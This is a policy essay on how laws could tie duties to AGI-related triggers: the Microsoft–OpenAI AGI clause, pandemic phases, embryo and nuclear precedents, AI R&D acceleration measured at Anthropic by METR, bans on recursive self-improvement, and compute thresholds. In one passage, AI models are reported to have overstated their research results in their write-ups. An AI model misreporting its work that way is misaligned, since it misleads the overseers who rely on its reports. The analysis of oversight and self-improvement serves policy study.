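| As OpenAI described them in 2023 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The Charter's definition | Microsoft's rights, for the AGI system | None announced |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in 2024 | OpenAI | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Unclear, because reports conflict | Reportedly 2030 |
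| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | Not published | Revenue share, exclusivity, research rights | 2030 for research, 2032 for models and products |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The companies dropped the AGI clause as part of the same deal. Both praised the "certainty" and "predictability" of the new terms, so they evidently valued removing the clause, but the difficulty of defining AGI probably did not prompt the renegotiation.

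### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Just over four months later, on September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had chaired the board that was supposed to decide the question in 2023, told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected. He thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI if people wanted to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether this model was it (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He closed the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

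A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that contractual triggers no longer depended on the term, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now has nothing to lose by using it as one.

Shortly before, Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He said that declaring AGI would have no significance, though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but disagreed that it was irrelevant. He told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.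 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, also announced that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Astra had just done well on, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

Brockman's welcome would have been a much more serious act under the terms in force that February, when a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and a favourable verdict would have ended a stream of payments to Microsoft. OpenAI would have had a reason to say "AGI" and Microsoft a reason to deny it, whatever Astra could do. By September the word had no financial consequences, and Brockman used it freely. The change in terms may explain this, but Astra was also a far better model than anything OpenAI had in the spring. An outsider therefore can't tell how much OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI reflects the model's abilities and how much it reflects the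 company's financial interests.

### What a regulator can and can't learn from the clause

The best evidence in this case is how Microsoft and OpenAI revised their own agreement. At first, one party decided whether AGI had been reached. The companies then added a financial test that made an early declaration unlikely, later brought in outside verifiers, and finally replaced the decision with dates. Each change reduced what OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI. A legislature that let developers declare that they had reached AGI would start where Microsoft and OpenAI did. It would probably have the opposite problem, because developers would have a strong incentive not to make a declaration that brought them duties instead of freedom.

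OpenAI never made a formal declaration under the clause and the panel never gave a verdict, so the case provides no evidence about whether competent experts could agree that a system was AGI, which is what a regulator would most like to know. The clause's history therefore does not prove that a public trigger must fail.

A regulator's position also differs from that of Microsoft and OpenAI because it doesn't collect or owe a share of OpenAI's revenue. A law can give it power to inspect unreleased models and require it to publish its criteria, and courts can review its decisions. It may still have other interests, such as a government's wish to protect a national champion.

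The companies could also replace the milestone with a date, because they were dividing money and a date works about as well for that. If AGI came in 2028, Microsoft would get somewhat more than under the old clause, and if it came in 2035, somewhat less. The public can't protect its safety the same way, because a rule that required strict precautions from January 1, 2030, regardless of what AI could do, might take effect years after the danger began or burden companies for years before it did.

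### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI made another commitment that depends on the approach of AGI, this time about safety. In its 2018 Charter, the company says it is concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

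The OpenAI Charter's trigger is unusually exact for a phase trigger because it includes a probability and a period, which "approach" in section 1535 of the defence law lacks. But the Charter doesn't specify who would make the estimate, how OpenAI would decide that a competitor was value-aligned, or what assistance would consist of. The words "typical" and "might" also leave the company free to choose a different test later.

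Willison reported in April 2026 that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019, so its commitment was still in place on the day the Microsoft clause disappeared. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* used to describe the board's task of deciding when OpenAI has reached AGI, but it now sets out the board's role without mentioning that task.

Whether the promise binds OpenAI today depends partly on which definition of AGI is used. The latest forecast from Google DeepMind's Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, which is better than even and well within two years. But his forecast was for the field, not his own laboratory, and "minimal AGI" is a lower standard than the Charter's. One could argue from his estimate that at least one rival is now close, or deny it by using the Charter's definition. The promise also applies only if another project gets close before OpenAI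 succeeds, so OpenAI can release itself by announcing that it has AGI. If Brockman is right that it already does, the promise expired without anyone invoking it.

### Pandemic phases and the contracts behind them

The World Health Organization has used declared stages in practice. Its 2009 guidance on pandemic influenza divided the path to a pandemic into six phases, mostly by how far a new virus had spread. Phase 5 required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, the pandemic itself, also required them in at least one country in another region. These criteria were much clearer than any definition of AGI, because laboratories could identify the virus and health ministries could count the cases.

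WHO's pandemic phases still caused trouble when swine flu (H1N1) spread from North America in spring 2009. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and phase 5 on April 29, then stayed there for six weeks. The virus had reached other regions, but most cases were mild, and several governments, including Britain's, urged WHO to consider severity before declaring phase 6. The criteria for that phase did not mention severity. On June 11, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Director-General Margaret Chan declared phase 6 and said in the same statement that she expected the pandemic to be moderate, at least in its early days.

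Governments cared about the number on WHO's scale because they had tied other commitments to it. Several European countries had signed "sleeping" contracts for vaccine that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Britain had agreements with two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, for up to 132 million doses. According to Deirdre Hine's independent review of the British response (2010), the disease turned out to be milder than planners had feared, one dose protected most people where they had expected to need two, and the contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no break clause. The government had to negotiate its order from that company down to about 35 million doses.

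Suspicion about motives followed, as it had between Microsoft and OpenAI. In the *BMJ*, the journalists Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter (2010) reported that experts who had helped to write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had taken money from drug companies that stood to gain from it. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee's members secret. In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg reported to WHO's member states that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the declaration. But it criticised the secrecy and asked for simpler phases and a proper measure of severity.

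WHO's response is worth copying. Its 2013 guidance kept global phases, now four of them, but deliberately separated them from what individual countries should do. The phases would describe the state of the world, and each government would act on its own assessment of the risk to its people. An AI regulator could likewise publish its opinion that AGI is near, which might help planners, while each legal duty has its own condition. A mistaken announcement would then embarrass the regulator but wouldn't trigger any legal obligations.

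People may ignore an official announcement if nothing follows from it, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest legal alarm, on January 30, 2020. Many governments did little until March 11, when Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal force at the time. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) described February 2020 as a lost month.

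Member states have since moved part of the way back. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since September 19, 2025 for most countries (the United States rejected them), add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease qualifies if it is already an international emergency, requires a faster and better coordinated international response, and meets, or is at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: it has spread widely within several countries, it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and it is causing substantial social or economic disruption. The criteria now cover severity, which phase 6 left out. Judging "high risk" still requires a forecast, but of things like full hospitals, which people can check a month later. WHO's temporary recommendations in an emergency lapse after three months unless it renews them, so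 ending them doesn't require proof that the danger has passed.

AI differs from pandemic influenza in who can see the evidence. Thousands of laboratories and hospitals with no stake in the answer could detect H1N1, while the best evidence about an unreleased model is held by the company that built it. Influenza pandemics also recur, so WHO had false starts to learn from and could revise its phases before the next one, whereas a regulator waiting for AGI would get only one attempt.

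### Fourteen days

The limit on human embryo research is a better precedent for people who think that AGI has no natural boundary. Mary Warnock's committee, which advised the British government in 1984, found that embryo development is a continuous process with no single stage after which research plainly becomes wrong. (OpenAI wrote something similar in 2023, when it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence".) The committee still drew a line, reasoning that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

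The Warnock Committee chose the primitive streak, a thickening that appears about two weeks after fertilisation and marks the start of the body's axis. After that an embryo can no longer split into twins, so it is roughly the point at which one embryo can become at most one person. Parliament put this into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. No licence may allow anyone to keep an embryo after the streak has appeared, and the law treats the streak as having appeared after 14 days at the latest. A scientist who sees the streak on day 13 must therefore stop that day, and the 14-day limit applies even if a scientist reports seeing no streak.

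The October 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had the same structure for research rights, which would end with the experts' verdict or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. In both cases, the fixed date limits the harm from a dispute over whether the stage has been reached. Legislators who want a rule to depend on AGI could similarly have a duty begin when a regulator finds that AGI is near or when a simple, measurable condition is met, so that a deadlock over the definition can't postpone the duty forever.

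The embryo rule also supports the idea that people can agree on a limit before it restricts anyone's work. For 25 years it barely restricted researchers, since nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. The first real test came in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend the limit then grew quickly. The International Society for Stem Cell Research took research beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work in 2021, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended an extension to 28 days. Supporters of an early AGI law should expect it to hold at first and then come under similar pressure, though the companies affected would be much richer than embryologists.

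The 14-day limit works because embryos develop at much the same rate, so an embryo's age indicates its stage of development. AI has no comparable timetable. The 2030 date in the contract was a commercial compromise, unrelated to any property of a model.

Developmental stages are becoming a less reliable basis for limits in biology too. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew embryo-like structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm. After eight days in culture, they resembled a 14-day embryo. In a 2017 paper in *eLife*, John Aach and colleagues had warned that engineered structures might skip the primitive streak and still develop features that trouble people, such as a rudimentary ability to feel pain. They recommended tying limits directly to those features. AI already resembles the engineered structures more than the embryo, because developers can build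 systems that acquire abilities in almost any order. A model that proves famous theorems but still fails at ordinary office tasks has skipped the stage that was meant to trigger regulation.

### Counting kilograms

Nuclear inspectors almost never declare what stage a country has reached. Diplomats and journalists argue about whether a country is a "threshold state", meaning one that could build a bomb quickly if it chose to, and the term is about as contested as "close to AGI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't need the term for its inspections. Its safeguards agreements aim at the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, which its safeguards glossary defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making one bomb,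 allowing for material lost in manufacture.

A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which at 60% enrichment takes about 42 kilograms of uranium (25 ÷ 0.6). The IAEA estimated that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities. Anyone can check this arithmetic, so governments could accept the figure even if they disagreed completely about Iran's intentions.

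Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency decides how often to inspect material partly by estimating how long it would take to turn each kind into the metal parts of a weapon. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that is days to weeks, and inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first, it is three to twelve months, and inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a year. Inspectors can schedule these visits without forecasting when a country will become a nuclear power. For AI, this suggests regulating an ingredient that inspectors can count, and inspecting it more often the faster someone could turn it into something dangerous.

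Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a bomb with far less material than the IAEA's quantities, and that the agency should cut its figures to roughly an eighth. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium. This dispute over where to set the threshold didn't stop inspectors from using the existing figures. Missing information does more harm, because a precise threshold is little use when inspectors can't measure the material. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors lost access to the stockpile and could no longer confirm where it was.

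Computing power is less like uranium than it seems, though it is the obvious counterpart for AI. Physics fixes the amount of plutonium that a given weapon design needs, while AI developers learn to get more out of the same number of operations every year. Model weights can also be copied, so a thief can run a stolen model on a thousand machines while the original stays where it was. Someone who steals a kilogram of uranium has only that kilogram, and the owner's records show that it is missing.

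## Can AI speeding up its own development be the trigger?

Nuclear inspectors check some material monthly and some yearly, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A growing number of people also want to regulate AI based on speed. Their preferred trigger is AI R&D acceleration, which means AI progress speeds up because AI systems do part of the research and development. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI.

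This trigger doesn't require anyone to decide whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, or which person to compare it with. The rate of progress also determines how long governments have to react. If AI progress had doubled in speed when the EU's AI Act was proposed, the three and a half years before the Act took effect would have brought seven years of progress at the old pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* warns that the speedup could be more extreme, since some economic models predict that automated research could compress many years of progress into months. A regulator who knew that such a period had begun could expect existing rules to go out of date soon, even without knowing which new danger would come first.

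### Rate, cause and duration

The quantity to measure is the current rate of progress divided by a baseline rate. If an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the ratio is 2.

Whether AI speeding up its own development can be the trigger depends on the scale used to measure progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, gives the example of a baseline year in which a developer trains with three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which produces an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

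The choice of baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Human researchers largely invented that technique. A baseline from before reasoning models would make today's pace look more unusual, and might lead regulators to credit AI with a speed-up that people had achieved.

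So a regulator also needs to know how much of the acceleration AI caused. A company that speeds up by hiring people or buying chips has to keep paying for more of them, whereas an AI that speeds up research can help build a better AI researcher. The regulator then has to judge whether the faster rate will last. A single large jump in capability may be dangerous, but it doesn't shorten the time available to prepare for the next one.

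### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy includes all three of these elements. Its threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met by a "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities.

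The doubling is relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant the rate of progress, and called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy's substance. But the threshold would be reached at very different times under the two readings.

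The company's own example shows why. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress while training compute still triples each year, an 81-fold gain in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, tripling algorithmic progress without extra experimental compute takes roughly nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, rising to perhaps ten by late 2026 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

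A rule triggered when AI doubled researchers' productivity would therefore start much earlier than one triggered when the pace of progress doubled. By July 2026, Kwa (2026) calculated, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, where staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged a claimed fourfold productivity gain there very unlikely.

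### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The first real test of this kind of threshold was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the assessors saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to test those models.

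METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR could date unreleased models by when most employees got access, rather than waiting for a public launch. It found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

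When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also had evidence it couldn't publish. From all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The limit to well-specified tasks matters because a task with a clear answer is easier to grade and train for than deciding which research question is worth a year's work.

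Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump, when Anthropic introduced a new and larger family of models called Mythos, could explain the data from the public models alone. With the unreleased internal models included, a jump is no longer enough to explain the data, but a jump followed by a faster rate might be. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one matched the points quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but a law with a threshold of 2 would not apply.

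Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. This is a problem for public verification of the trigger, because the best proof that a company has found a way to speed up AI research may help its competitors do the same. A regulator could examine the evidence in confidence, as METR did, but a company that challenged the finding in court would probably have to let a judge see it too.

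### Just below two

METR published a second document the same day, about Anthropic's August public risk report. In that report, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was slightly below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

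A ratio of 1.97 is below 2, so the public sentence was defensible, but it was misleading because nobody could measure the ratio to within a few hundredths. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

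METR had also criticised the previous report, from February, in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Both times METR agreed with the company's conclusion about the level of risk but not with how the company had supported it.

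### Met by expectation

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

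The policy allows this because its wording is "observe or expect". Including "expect" makes the trigger much more useful as a warning, since a company that has to wait for proof will get it late. But it also makes the trigger depend on a forecast, as judging the approach of AGI does, and forecasts of acceleration have a poor record so far. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic at least had plans and data for the next models, which no outside forecaster had.

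The response was modest, and the policy's measures for this threshold don't include a pause. Anthropic says it will pursue ambitious research on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for bad behaviour, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. It had launched the security projects by April. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist the best-equipped states, are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.

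The firmest duty requires an outside body to review any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the threshold. But the company met the threshold because of models it expects to build, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. A statute could avoid this problem, which arises because the threshold describes a company's rate of progress, by applying the duty to the developer instead of to particular models. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027, at most six months after the last, and should show how the company reads the rule.

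### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had been important in late 2025. It published little of the evidence for this figure and called the judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagree about the share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now ran far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This is close to the labour gain Cotra derived, but it is very loose evidence.

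Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this matters a great deal. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. Once he counts the extra experimental compute separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

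This is partly a dispute about what "caused by AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could credit AI with the whole gain. The company's policy lists compute among the "other factors", which favours Tadepalli's way of counting. The choice between the two would make little difference to the verdict, though, because the policy's test is only whether automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and 40% could well be substantial. A law that required AI to be the main cause would depend on settling this dispute, which economists could argue about for years.

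It is even harder to tell whether the acceleration will last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and that research produces better models. He argues that a doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of compute would block any large gain, but shortages could still appear later. Cotra points out that even maintaining the present rate requires more and more help from AI, because discoveries get harder to make and the number of human staff grows only about as fast as before.

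### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, a month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

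Two other studies from the same month tested how well AI can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they had already seen the method.

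Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* had a more favourable result. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks and let it design the experiments and draw the conclusions. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the study tested the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

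These findings concern different parts of research, so they don't contradict each other. A company can speed up without AI inventing anything if people supply the ideas and AI lets them try ten in the time they used to try two. That fits Epoch's result, and *TasteVal* suggests that AI can also help decide which experiments are worth running. But AI can also write most of a company's code without speeding up its progress much. If programming takes a fifth of a project's time and the rest is spent waiting for training runs and interpreting them, doing all the programming instantly makes the project only 1.25 times as fast.

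The companies may also differ. Anthropic could be using AI more heavily in research, or its recent pace could look exceptional because it had a slow period before late 2025. A trigger applied to each developer separately might then cover Anthropic but not Google DeepMind, while a field-wide trigger set at a ratio of 2 might cover neither.

Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Things may have changed within two months, or he may have been using the term loosely. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If discoveries were getting harder and AI made up for it, AI would have contributed a great deal while the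 rate stayed the same. A trigger based on the ratio would not detect that the company had come to depend on AI for its progress.

### Why the data lag behind

The rate of progress can change many months before anyone can demonstrate it. Suppose an index stands at 100 and has been rising by 12 points a year. On January 1 the rate doubles to 24. The developer finishes a model every three months, and each score could be wrong by up to 4 points in either direction. For simplicity, every score is exactly right, but the analysts don't know that.

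| Months after the change | Score on the old trend | Measured score | Possible gain over the old trend | What fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103 | 106 | −1 to 7 | No change at all |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 2 to 10 | One jump, or a faster rate |
| 9 | 109 | 118 | 5 to 13 | One jump of 5 to 10 points, or a faster rate |
| 12 | 112 | 124 | 8 to 16 | One jump of 8 to 10 points, or a faster rate |
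| 15 | 115 | 130 | 11 to 19 | Only a faster rate |

After six months, the analysts know that something has changed. They need another nine months to rule out a one-time jump in scores, because a jump big enough to explain the latest score would be too big to fit the score at six months. By then, 15 months in, the developer has made 30 points of progress, which would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. If the public sees each model three months after the company does, outsiders need 18 months.

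More data would shorten the delay, which is a good reason to require developers to report on internal models. A lower standard of proof would also shorten it. A regulator willing to act when a faster rate was merely the more likely explanation might act after six or nine months, but would sometimes be wrong. Less reliable tests would lengthen the delay, and the tests are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

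Something like this has already happened with METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR first estimated a doubling every seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster figure. METR's later update, with more and longer tasks, also showed much faster progress.

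### Banning the loop

Representative Casar wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement. It would cover only something that plainly could lead to superintelligence, unlike the list of precursors in his wider bill with Senator Sanders. Congress would still have to specify how much of the work of building AI can be done by AI itself. The wider bill uses the word "automate", which is a poor guide now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

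| What the ban might forbid | Whom it would affect in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI to build AI | Every leading developer | Outlaws ordinary programming tools |
| AI changing a model or its training with no human involved | Some developers, for part of their work | A person can approve changes without reading them |
| AI doing the entire research process | Probably nobody | Takes effect only when the loop is complete |
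| AI doubling a developer's rate of progress | Anthropic, arguably | The developer may not know until months later |

The second version seems closest to what people fear, and some work already comes near it. If 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed a human, about 12% didn't, though many of those may have had nothing to do with training AI. Anthropic's systems were doing about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. The main question in any prosecution would be whether such supervision counts as human involvement.

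A different problem with the fourth version is that a rate of progress is an outcome, and developers can't obey a ban on an outcome they can't predict. Good analysts with the same data got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a ratio would be a bad basis for a prison sentence. It is still a reasonable trigger for reports, inspections and preparation, where an error of a few tenths does little harm.

Companies would also fight hard over the wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A ban that stopped this would threaten Anthropic's future, so its lawyers would look for any reading of "automate" that permitted it.

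A better condition would describe something a developer decides to do. Anthropic's policy has such a condition, requiring its risk reports to cover any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A statute could define that activity by how much computing power the AI controls and how long it works without a person choosing the next experiment, and could require the developer to get permission before starting. The developer would know in advance whether the rule applied. It could try to evade the rule by splitting the work into smaller projects or having an employee approve every step without thinking, so inspectors would need access to the logs.

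Tadepalli's analysis supports limiting the computing power used for research and development. Inspectors could measure this computing power without deciding how much of the work was automated, but the limit would also slow experiments that people design.

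## Can training compute or company size stand in for the phase?

Most laws on advanced AI already depend on computing power, but they count only the operations used to train a model, not those used in the rest of the developer's research. Some also consider the developer's revenue. Neither test requires defining AGI or measuring a rate of progress, so a legislature might hope that one of these numbers will pass a chosen threshold at about the time AI becomes dangerous.

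### Counting operations

Training compute appeals to legislators mainly because developers can estimate it before a training run, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out. Compute also correlates strongly with capability among models of a given type, according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that governments can track who is acquiring the resources for a large run and can roughly predict the resulting model's capabilities using "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to what went into it.

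For an ordinary language model, the estimate takes one line:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change.

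Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ that American laws use. The smaller model would cross 10²⁵ at about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger one would cross 10²⁶ at about 42 trillion.

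After training, a developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the chips' running time by the speed they achieved. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a European Commission example in which 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips produced 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half its rated maximum. An inspector with a data centre's logs could check a developer's figure this way without knowing how the model works.

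The formula is easy to misapply. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula should use the smaller number, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the larger number gives about 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put the model far over the EU's threshold.

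### The thresholds in force

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had crossed it at the time, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold at 10²³, a thousandth as much, so even its drafters did not treat a given number of operations as equally dangerous in every kind of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures kept the general threshold.

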